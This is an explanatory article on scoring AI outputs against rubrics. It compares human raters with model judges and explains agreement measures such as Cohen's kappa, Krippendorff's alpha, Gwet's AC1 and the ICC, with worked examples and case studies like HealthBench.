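# Human raters and model judges in AI evaluation: reliability, quoted evidence and what belongs in the record

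## How AI outputs are scored against a rubric

Rubric-based scoring is a method of evaluating AI systems on tasks that have no answer key. Code can score a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with the key, which Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen call easy in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. It can also run a program's tests or check a database for a flight booking. But a good research report or piece of advice can be worded in many ways, and code that looks for an expected pattern tends to reject valid answers that don't match it, as Anthropic warns in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A human rater or a model therefore has to read the output and judge it.

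A rubric is a set of written criteria, with a scale, that a scorer applies. Each criterion, such as "states the application deadline", gets its own score. Rubrics come from educational measurement. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that criteria should be explicit, organised, independent of one another and checkable by a second scorer. A human who scores outputs is a rater. A language model that scores them is a model judge, which much of the literature calls an "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), "autograder" or "automated grader".

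### From prompt to record

Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, gives an example of why scoring is difficult. A public-service chatbot correctly explains who qualifies for a government benefit but leaves out the application deadline. One rater passes the answer because the eligibility rules are accurate, while another fails it because a citizen who followed the advice could miss the deadline.

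When raters give an output different scores, adjudication settles the disagreement and sets the final score. It might be a discussion, a ruling by a senior expert or a majority vote. Tallam is wary of votes and averages because they discard the reason for the disagreement. If the rubric asked for the deadline and a rater didn't notice that the output left it out, someone should correct that rater's score. If the rubric never mentioned deadlines, the evaluator should amend it and recheck the earlier batches.

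The final score then enters the validated record, the set of scores that the evaluator endorses as its finding and that others may cite or audit. Others may also use these as reference scores, which they treat as correct when checking another scorer, such as a model judge. The record may also include each rater's original score, the version of the rubric, and a quoted span for each score, which is a word-for-word passage of the output, with its location, cited to justify the score.

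### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent scoring gives the same result. It is poor for the benefits answer, because two raters gave the same text opposite verdicts.

Suppose the evaluator responds by cutting the rubric down to one criterion, "states the eligibility rules correctly". Both raters now pass the answer, and the next fifty raters probably would too. The scores are very reliable, but the citizen still misses the deadline. The rubric lacks validity, which is how far a score measures what the evaluator wants it to measure. Here, the evaluator presumably wants to measure whether a citizen can use the answer to get the benefit.

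If the evaluator instead adds a compulsory criterion for the deadline, the raters again agree, but this time the answer fails. Because the raters agree under both rubrics, their agreement alone can't show which rubric is good. Someone with authority over the service has to settle that by deciding what the chatbot is for.

Propel met the same problem when it built tests of how well models answer questions about SNAP, the US food-stamp programme. A shopping tool built on a model that does not know SNAP excludes hot food could lead someone to try to buy a rotisserie chicken with their benefits. But Propel also found that accurate facts alone fall well short of what people need from such a tool, so it tested for more than facts.

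Reliability matters because scores that depend on who did the scoring are of little use. Anthropic advises that a good test task is one on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict. Raw agreement can overstate reliability, since two scorers who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance, so evaluators also report chance-corrected agreement, such as Cohen's kappa.

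### Scales, points and comparisons

The simplest way to score is to rate a single answer on a scale. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a model rated answers from 1 to 10 for overall quality. A single overall score is holistic, whereas an analytic rubric scores each quality separately. *ICBCBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial research reports, uses detailed analytic rubrics, each with 100 points typically spread over 12 to 16 sub-dimensions. Scales capture degrees of quality, but the difference between a 6 and a 7 can be unclear.

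Yes/no criteria with points remove some of that doubt. The scorer decides only whether the answer meets each criterion, and arithmetic does the rest. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of AI research agents on everyday tasks, uses the usual formula:

score = (total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all criteria)

Suppose the benefits rubric gives 5 points for correct eligibility rules, 2 for saying where to apply and 3 for the deadline. An answer that omits only the deadline scores 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7. Some rubrics also subtract points for specified faults. In *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source scoring framework, Rao and Callison-Burch leave negative weights out of the denominator and keep the result between 0 and 1. If the answer also included an invented rule, with a 4-point penalty, its score would fall to (7 − 4) ÷ 10, or 0.3.

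If the pass mark is 0.6, the answer passes with a respectable-looking 0.7 even though it could make the citizen lose the benefit. The evaluator can give the deadline more weight, or fail any answer that doesn't meet the deadline criterion, whatever its total. Either way, the weights reflect a judgment about what matters, which the arithmetic can obscure.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) uses yes/no criteria because human annotators can label them reproducibly, while graded scores need a carefully designed scale and much more subjective calibration. Writing yes/no criteria takes a lot of work. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria to cover the 5,000 dialogues in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Some qualities also do not divide cleanly into yes and no. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend yes/no items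 where a threshold is defensible and ordered levels where gradations are meaningful.

In pairwise comparison, the scorer sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie, without giving either an absolute score. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rank unlabelled work from humans and models. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. It has no ceiling, because evaluators can always bring in a stronger opponent.

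Comparing two outputs is often easier than rating each one, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems, from 15 pairs for 6 systems to 190 for 20. Comparison also misses failures that both outputs share. If two chatbots both leave out a required deadline, the judge still picks one as the better answer.

### What a model judge receives and returns

A model judge works from a prompt, much as a rater works from an instruction sheet. *Model Grading*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s evaluation software, Inspect, describes a standard case. The judge receives the original question, the answer, the criterion and grading instructions. It returns reasoning followed by a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect, and the software extracts the last grade in the text.

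For the benefits chatbot, the judge would get the citizen's question, the chatbot's reply and a rubric line such as "states the application deadline". If the reply omitted the deadline, the judge would return a sentence or two noting the omission and a grade of "I".

Other evaluators give the judge different material. In *SaaSBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that build business software, the judge receives a rubric and a piece of evidence, such as a screenshot of a web page, and returns a number with a brief explanation. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) adds a reference answer, a known correct solution for comparison. A reference answer can reduce judging errors considerably. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and in 14 of 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as correct. With a reference answer in the prompt, the failures fell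 to 3. GPT-4 had written those reference answers itself, without seeing the answers it would judge, so in many cases it could apparently solve the problem but had been misled by the wrong answers.

Evaluators also choose how many criteria to include in each request. Rao and Callison-Burch send the judge each criterion separately, so that a good impression on one point is less likely to influence the verdict on another. With three judges and ten criteria, each answer requires thirty requests. The judge gives a written reason for each verdict, which helps a person audit it, but Rao and Callison-Burch caution that these reasons are rationalisations after the fact and do not replace human review.

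Model judges usually run with some randomness, so the grade for a borderline answer can change from one run to the next, as AISI notes. Lowering the randomness reduces this variation but does not always eliminate it. If an evaluator using Inspect does not specify a judge, the software by default uses the model under test to grade its own answers.

### How model judges spread

For years, researchers scored generated text automatically with formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how similar an output is to a reference text. The scores matched human judgment rather poorly, especially on open-ended tasks. In early 2023, several groups tried having a chatbot score the text instead. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) reported that ChatGPT could evaluate summaries with the methods human evaluators use, and that in some cases its scores matched human judgments better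 than those from existing formulas. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure for scoring text with GPT-4. Liu and colleagues gave the model a description of the task and a definition of one quality, such as coherence on a scale of 1 to 5, and had it write the evaluation steps. They then put those steps, the article and the summary into a form with a blank for the score. Because models tend to give whole numbers, which produces many ties, they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the model would give it. For example, if the model gives a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, the final score is 3.4.

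Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores for summaries had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings across four qualities (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). The best earlier method they tested reached 0.474, so GPT-4 was an improvement, but its rankings were still far from matching people's. GPT-4 also scored model-written summaries above human-written ones, even where human judges preferred the human text.

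MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions built by Zheng and colleagues, produced the result that did most to make model judges seem credible. Six models answered the questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with humans over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. On the first part of the questions, agreement was 85% between GPT-4 and humans and 81% between humans.

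Those percentages exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers switched order. Including them lowers agreement to 66% and 63%. The two rates are close either way, but they measure only agreement about which answer is preferred. People can prefer a clear, friendly answer about benefits even if it omits the deadline.

Models now routinely score AI outputs against rubrics. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a RAND tool for stress-testing model judges, describes the growing use of such judges in benchmarks. Chen and colleagues trace how rubrics spread from evaluation to training, where the rubric score is the reward a model learns to increase. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model this way, spending about $12 on judging. Its average rubric score on a validation set rose from 0.756 to 0.795. When a different model judged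 fresh answers, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance.

Evaluators differ in how they treat human and model scores. Patwardhan and colleagues offer an automated grader for GDPval but do not consider it a full substitute for industry experts, and the experts' comparisons remain the main result. *Crypto Accounting Bench* reports a weighted sum of one model judge's verdicts as its score. An evaluator of the benefits chatbot could easily have both human and model scores for the same answer. This raises the question of which scores can be reported as the finding, and it is disputed whether the model's scores belong in the validated record at all.

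## Measuring agreement between scorers

An evaluator who wants to report a model judge's scores usually has to show that the judge agrees with human raters. That agreement can look high or low depending on the formula. The same set of scores can give 84% agreement, a Cohen's kappa of 0.37 and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.79. The same formulas apply to two human raters and to a human rater and a model judge.

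### One hundred answers, two raters

Suppose two raters check 100 of the benefits chatbot's answers against one yes/no criterion, "states the application deadline". They score as follows:

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 77 | 8 | 85 |
| Rater A fails | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of answers to which both raters give the same score. Here they agree on 77 + 7 = 84 of the 100 answers, or 84%. The measure works for any fixed set of scores and is easy to interpret. If the evaluator swapped one rater for the other, 16 of the 100 scores would change.

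Chance can inflate percent agreement. Artstein gives an extreme case in which people mark the places where a text renames a gene. Only about 200 of the text's roughly 19,000 tokens (words or parts of words) are in those places. If two people each marked 200 tokens with none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the tokens.

Chance-corrected coefficients try to remove this effect. Many of them have the same form:

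coefficient = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Pe can't be observed directly. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that it follows from a model of how raters would score if they had nothing in common to agree on. The coefficients differ because they use different models of chance agreement.

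**Cohen's kappa** measures agreement between two scorers who use unordered categories, such as pass and fail. It calculates the agreement expected by chance, Pe, from each scorer's own pass rate, assuming that the two score independently. In the example, both scorers would pass an answer 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time and both would fail it 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time, so Pe is 74.5%.

kappa = (0.84 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) = 0.095 ÷ 0.255 ≈ 0.37

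The raters achieved a little over a third of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 − Do ÷ De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). The evaluator finds De by pooling all 200 scores (170 passes and 30 fails) and calculating how often two scores drawn at random would differ: 2 × 170 × 30 ÷ (200 × 199) ≈ 0.256.

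alpha = 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.256 ≈ 0.38

Here alpha is almost the same as kappa, and the gap shrinks as the number of scores grows. The two differ more when one rater is more lenient. If rater A passed 95 answers and rater B passed only 75 of those 95, kappa would be 0.27 and alpha 0.22, because alpha computes chance agreement from the pooled scores rather than from each rater's own pass rate. Alpha also works with more than two raters, with ordered or numerical scales, and with missing scores, so it suits a project in which each rater scores only some of the outputs.

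**Gwet's AC1** is also for unordered categories, but it has a different chance term. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* defines this term for K categories as the sum of p × (1 − p) over all categories, divided by K − 1, where p is the share of all scores in a category. For two categories with shares of 0.85 and 0.15, the chance term is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255.

AC1 = (0.84 − 0.255) ÷ (1 − 0.255) = 0.585 ÷ 0.745 ≈ 0.79

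### When nearly everything passes

Suppose the chatbot is worse, and each rater passes only half of its answers. Both pass 42, both fail 42, and each again passes 8 that the other fails.

| Measure | Each rater passes 85% | Each rater passes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The raters disagree equally often in both cases. At a 50% pass rate, kappa and AC1 both put chance agreement at 50%, so the coefficients match. As the pass rate moves away from 50%, chance agreement rises towards 100% under kappa and falls towards 0% under AC1. At an 85% pass rate, chance agreement under kappa is only 25.5 points below perfect agreement, and the 16 points of disagreement make up most of that gap.

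Because of this base-rate problem, kappa can be zero even when raters agree on almost every item. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored 14 AI models on one attribute and agreed on 13, yet kappa was 0.00. This happens when one rater gives every model the same score. On another attribute they agreed on all 14, and the paper again reported a kappa of 0.00. If every score is identical, kappa's formula gives zero divided by zero, so this second 0.00 is better read as "undefined" than as "no agreement".

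*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) recounts a dispute among statisticians over whether this is a flaw in kappa. Gwet objects that kappa calculates chance agreement from every score, as though the raters had assigned all of them at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is very hard for any measure to show high reliability when the subjects are nearly all alike.

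For an evaluator who needs to find the bad answers, Kraemer's reply seems stronger. In the first example, at least one rater failed 23 of the 100 answers, but both failed only 7. The raters usually agree that a typical answer is fine, but they often disagree about which answers are bad. This disagreement lowers kappa much more than AC1. Two raters who each passed 85% of the answers at random would have an expected kappa of 0 but an AC1 of about 0.66. In Artstein's gene example, AC1 is about 0.98 for two people whose findings didn't overlap.

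A low kappa doesn't prove that the raters are careless, though. Menzner and Leidner describe aircraft engineers who tick possible defects on a checklist. Almost every box should stay empty, and confirming that a defect is absent is part of the job. If the evaluator mainly wants to know how often a second scorer would change the result, percent agreement is the direct answer. An evaluator who wants to know whether scorers can tell good outputs from bad ones needs kappa or alpha, preferably on a batch with a fair number of failures. (The result then describes that batch, not the chatbot's usual answers.)

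Menzner and Leidner advise evaluators to choose the main coefficient before seeing the results, and to report it with the raw agreement, the share of positive scores and at least one alternative. Evaluators who choose afterwards may be tempted to pick the most flattering figure. The choice also matters for model judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that kappa was 33 to 41 points below raw agreement on MT-Bench across 21 judges.

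### Scores on a scale

On a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Ordinary kappa treats them alike. Cohen introduced a weighted version for ordered scores in 1968, according to Banerjee et al. (1999), in *Beyond kappa*. Quadratic weighted kappa, a common form, gives each disagreement a weight equal to the squared distance between the two scores:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) ÷ (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

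weight = (difference between the scores)² ÷ (number of levels − 1)²

Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement in proportion to the square of the gap, so on the five-point scale a one-point gap has a weight of 1/16 and a four-point gap has a weight of 1. The geospatial raters disagreed most about how easily people could get and run each model, but always by a single level, and their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.912. This weighting is reasonable if the evaluator will average the scores. If a pass mark lies between the two levels, however, a one-level disagreement reverses the verdict but still has a weight of only 1/16.

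For numerical scores, such as totals out of 100, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* describes a standard model in which each score is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the output, an effect of the rater and a leftover error. Each effect has a variance: Vs for real differences between outputs, Vr for differences in how lenient the raters are, and Ve for error. There are two main versions of the ICC:

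consistency = Vs ÷ (Vs + Ve)

absolute agreement = Vs ÷ (Vs + Vr + Ve)

A difference in leniency between raters lowers absolute agreement but not consistency. Suppose one rater scores five answers 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, and a stricter rater scores the same answers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The variance between answers (Vs) is 2.5, the variance between raters (Vr) is 2 and the residual variance (Ve) is 0. Consistency is a perfect 1, but absolute agreement is 2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 2), or about 0.56.

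The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between these raters is also 1. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it ignores a constant difference between them. With a pass mark of 6, the lenient rater passes four answers and the strict one passes two. A model judge that gives every answer two points too many could correlate perfectly with the raters and still pass answers they would fail.

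Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the ICC for both consistency and absolute agreement, along with a simpler one-way ICC. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, the scorers differ systematically. Consistency may be enough when one scorer handles every output and only the order matters. An evaluator who applies a pass mark, or divides the outputs among several raters, needs absolute agreement.

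The ICC also depends on whether it describes one rater or an average of several. Averaging the two raters above halves the leniency variance, and absolute agreement rises from 0.56 to 0.71. The higher figure would be misleading if only one rater scored the remaining answers. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ten forms of the ICC, so readers need to know which form a report used to interpret "ICC = 0.71".

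### What "substantial" agreement means

Many papers describe their coefficients in words, usually those Landis and Koch (1977) used in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*: 0 to 0.20 is "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but thought the scale a useful guide.

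The same quality of scoring can get different labels. In the 100-answer example, the raters' agreement is "fair" when most answers pass and "substantial" when half do. Kappa also depends on the number of categories. If two raters are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors and equally common categories, their kappa is 0.49 with two categories and 0.69 with ten. The labels suit AC1 even less, since Landis and Koch wrote them for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate to apply them to AC1.

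In *RECITE*, Ro and Abbasi-Asl (2026) had GPT-4o score proposed changes to the entry rules of clinical trials and compared its scores with those of ten experts. For scores on a scale from 0 to 4, the quadratic weighted kappa was 0.694, or "substantial". For judgments of whether a change was acceptable, kappa was 0.292, or "fair", and varied widely. Agreement among the experts is a more useful benchmark than a universal threshold. The experts' weighted kappas with one another ranged from 0.531 to 0.823, so the judge was within the human range on the 0-to-4 scale.

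### Agreeing on answers and agreeing on systems

All these figures describe agreement on individual outputs. They don't measure whether the judge ranks chatbots in the right order, which may matter more to an evaluator comparing several of them.

Suppose three chatbots each give 100 answers, and human raters pass 80, 70 and 60 of them. For each chatbot, a model judge fails 15 answers that the raters passed and passes 15 that they failed. The judge agrees with the raters on only 70% of the answers, but its totals are also 80, 70 and 60, so it ranks the chatbots in the same order.

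A judge can agree with human raters on nearly every answer and still pick the wrong winner when two systems are close. Suppose raters pass 72 of 100 answers from one chatbot and 70 of 100 from another. The judge agrees with them on every answer except five bad ones from the second chatbot, which it passes. Agreement is 97.5%, yet the second chatbot now leads by 75 to 72. A few errors that all favour one system can distort a ranking more than many errors that cancel out. Because errors can cancel out, a high rank correlation between systems doesn't justify entering the judge's score for a particular answer in the record.

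### Giving the judge and the rater the same reference

Evaluators often compare a model judge's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with one another. The comparison is unfair if they check the judge against the average of several raters but each rater against only one other rater. Averaging cancels some of the raters' individual errors, which makes the average easier to agree with.

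A judge's measured agreement with human raters depends on whether it is compared with one rater or with the average of several. Suppose each rater's score is the true quality of the answer plus an independent error, and that quality and error have equal variance. Two raters' scores then have a correlation of 0.50. A judge that is exactly as accurate as a rater, with independent errors, has a correlation of 0.61 with the average of three raters. The judge's figure is higher only because it is compared with an average instead of a single rater.

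The solution is to hold out each rater in turn, average the others' scores, and compare both the judge and the held-out rater with that average. In this model, with three raters, both have a correlation of 0.58 with the average. The average must exclude the held-out rater because a rater's scores have a correlation of 0.82 with a three-rater average that includes them, which would make the judge look worse than it is.

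*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), a study of Indian languages, compared both model judges and human raters with individual raters. On one criterion, the average correlation was 0.418 between judges and individual raters and 0.474 between raters. The judges' correlation with the average of three raters was higher, at 0.519, and comparing that figure with 0.474 would have put them ahead of the humans.

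### The alternative annotator test

A matched comparison shows who is closer to the reference, but the gap might be due to luck. The evaluator also has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, given that a judge is much cheaper than a rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes/no answer to whether a judge may replace a rater ("annotator" is another word for a rater). They recommend at least three raters and say that 50 to 100 outputs are usually enough. The test has four steps:

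1. Hold out one rater. For each output, measure how well the judge matches the remaining raters, and how well the held-out rater matches them. For categories, this is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same score. For numbers, it is based on the squared differences from their scores.
2. Find the share of outputs on which the judge does at least as well as the held-out rater (J), and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge (H). Ties count towards both.
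3. Use a statistical test to check whether J is greater than H − ε. The allowance ε (epsilon) reflects the time and money that the judge saves.
4. Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose that, over 100 outputs, the judge matches the other raters better than rater A does on 8 outputs, worse on 12 and equally well on 80. J, the share of outputs on which the judge does at least as well as rater A, is 0.88. H, the share on which rater A does at least as well as the judge, is 0.92. If J is allowed to fall below H by up to 0.1, the judge doesn't win, because the result isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09). With an allowance of 0.2, the judge wins (p < 0.001).

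The allowance can therefore decide the outcome. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and almost every one failed when it was below 0.05. They suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, reasoning that experts are expensive and more reliable. This gives the judge the most leeway in expert work, where mistakes may also be the most serious. An evaluator should set the allowance in advance and explain the choice.

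The test also assumes that the raters, as a group, are close to the truth. When the scores are categories, Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's score. If two of three raters overlook a missing deadline, a judge does better on the test by overlooking it too. Weak raters can also let a poor judge pass, so Calderon and colleagues ask evaluators to report how well the raters agree and to use an allowance below 0.1 if agreement is low.

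The base-rate problem also appears in Calderon and colleagues' test of six models on SummEval, a set of summaries that experts had rated from 1 to 5. Mistral-v3 came out best on their measure of how often a judge does at least as well as a human rater, although its correlation with the experts was only 0.12. This was largely because of one criterion, consistency, for which the human score was 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral's scores were similarly skewed toward 5, while the other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would match most experts on most summaries without detecting any bad ones. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each criterion separately and offer a version of their measure that gives rare scores more weight.

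The same group of raters has to score all the outputs in the test, which is a practical limit because large projects often divide the work among many people. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of outputs with three human scores each, replaces one of the three with the judge's score, and compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the judge. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the raters alone have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha with the judge included has to stay above about 0.56 in 95% of the samples.

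Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated scorers whose true accuracy they knew. With 200 outputs, 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the raters passed, compared with fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones. With 100 outputs, 88% of the more accurate judges still passed. They found a similar pattern in a set of images with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

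A pass means little if the raters barely agree with each other. In the simulations, a judge that scored at random began to pass once the raters' alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass overall while disagreeing with a minority of raters. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four models passed against the raters as a whole, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

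Even with reliable raters, neither test can detect a mistake that the judge and the raters both make. If none of them notices that an answer gives last year's deadline, they agree perfectly and the judge passes both tests.

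## How reliable human raters are

Tests of model judges usually treat human scores as the reference, but human raters often disagree with one another, and how often depends heavily on the task. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians who scored answers to open clinical questions agreed 84.1% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.61. The experts who compared work for GDPval agreed 71% of the time. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled the same 90 items after reading only scientific abstracts. They agreed on fewer than half, with a kappa of 0.17.

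An evaluator can hardly check a model judge against raters whose kappa is that low. The judge might disagree with one rater on half the items, but the other rater disagrees with that rater just as often, so the evaluator can't tell which of the three is wrong. More raters or better instructions might help, depending on why the raters disagree.

### Why physicians disagree in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the causes of disagreement among physicians. They used a dataset for checking automated graders from HealthBench, the benchmark of medical conversations. In it, 186 physicians made 60,896 yes/no judgments of whether a chatbot's answer met a particular criterion. The judgments cover 34 criteria and 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer scored on one criterion. In 94% of the cases, exactly two physicians scored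 the answer.

The physicians passed 77% of the answers they scored and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Two physicians who each passed 77% of answers at random would disagree about 35% of the time, so chance-corrected agreement is a little under 0.4.

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model that treats each score as a sum of four parts:

score = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

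They then estimated how much each part adds to the variance of the scores:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Physicians differ little in leniency. A variance of 0.0043 means a physician's pass rate is typically about 7 percentage points above or below the average, compared with about 17 points for a criterion. Replacing the harshest and most lenient physicians would therefore barely reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 points. Even if every physician were equally lenient, the rate would fall by less than 1 point.

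The other 81.8% is specific to the individual case. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret it as noise, because physicians weigh the details of a case differently and the same physician might score it differently on another day. This overstates the noise, because their model has no separate term for the quality of each answer. Suppose one answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't. Two physicians may agree about both answers, but the difference between the answers still counts towards that 81.8%.

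The disagreement rate gives a rough way to separate real differences between answers from noise. For pairs of yes/no scores, the variance within cases is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18, so physicians' differences over the same case make up roughly 60% of the variance. Differences between answers that the physicians agree about make up a little over 20%.

Rewriting the worst criteria might not help much either. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, which is why the criterion explains 15.8% of the variance in scores. But it explains only about 4% to 7% of the variance in whether physicians disagree. Criteria that call for a value judgment had slightly more disagreement than factual ones. (With only 34 criteria, this comparison is fairly weak.)

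Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict which cases the physicians would disagree about. Predictions based on features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion scored 0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on a numerical representation of the whole text were no better than guessing. An evaluator therefore can't easily identify these cases in advance and send only those to extra raters.

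### Missing context and policy choices

Missing information was one of the few factors that clearly made a difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged 711 HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Some lacked context or had ambiguous wording, which a follow-up question could clear up. Others were uncertain only because the medical question itself is unsettled.

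| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more often when the medicine was uncertain, perhaps because they could agree that a good answer should admit it.

The tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement from case to case, so Borgohain and Mariathas consider the effect modest. Still, if missing context caused the whole difference, supplying it would cut the disagreement rate across these cases from about 19% to 13%. That is a best case, since they did not test this by adding the context and having physicians score the answers again.

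Adding context to a question can also change what is being tested. Someone who asks the benefits chatbot "Am I eligible?" may not mention their income, and a good chatbot would ask for it. Tallam argues in the Hindustan Times that when a query lacks critical context, the right response is to ask rather than guess. If the evaluator adds the income to the question, raters will probably agree more, but the test will no longer cover whether the chatbot asks. Here it would be better to leave the question unchanged and add a criterion for whether the chatbot asks about income.

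Some disagreements between raters are about policy. Tallam gives the example of a customer service bot that could either offer an immediate refund or suggest troubleshooting first. Raters who disagree about which is better may all understand the rubric, and the company has to decide which response it wants.

Disagreement among raters is sometimes part of the finding. If four out of ten people find a joke offensive, a majority vote labels it inoffensive, and an evaluator who wants to know how the public will react can't see from that label that 40% were offended.

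### Training, narrower questions and adjudication

When raters disagree because they understand the rubric differently, training can help. In *How2Everything* (2026), a benchmark of step-by-step instructions, raters look for failures serious enough to stop someone from reaching their goal, such as leaving the 30-day waiting period out of a guide to selling a share of a jointly owned flat. In early trials, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.27, and many raters either marked every departure from the reference instructions as critical or missed obvious failures in text that read smoothly.

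The researchers then revised the training material and added examples on the boundary between harmless variations and critical failures. They also gave applicants a short test and kept the best three. In the final round, alpha was 0.59. Because they changed both the training and the raters, it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven graduate students scored chatbot replies to people seeking mental-health support, attended a training workshop about their disagreements, and then scored again. Six matched the experts' scores more often after the workshop, by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The seventh got worse, and the researchers dropped that rater.

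Longer training doesn't guarantee that raters will agree. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), linguists in training spent a semester learning to label evaluative language, with homework and group discussions. They still agreed too little for the researchers to consider the labels reliable enough to train a classifier.

Narrower questions can also raise agreement. The raters for *How2Everything* listed every critical failure they saw, and the researchers reduced each list to a yes/no verdict on whether there was any failure. The alpha of 0.59 measures agreement on that verdict. When the researchers compared where each rater placed the first failure, alpha was 0.31. The raters and texts were the same, so the higher figure comes from comparing less detail. Two raters who fail an answer for different reasons count as agreeing, which is fine for a pass rate but less useful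 to a developer who needs to know what to fix.

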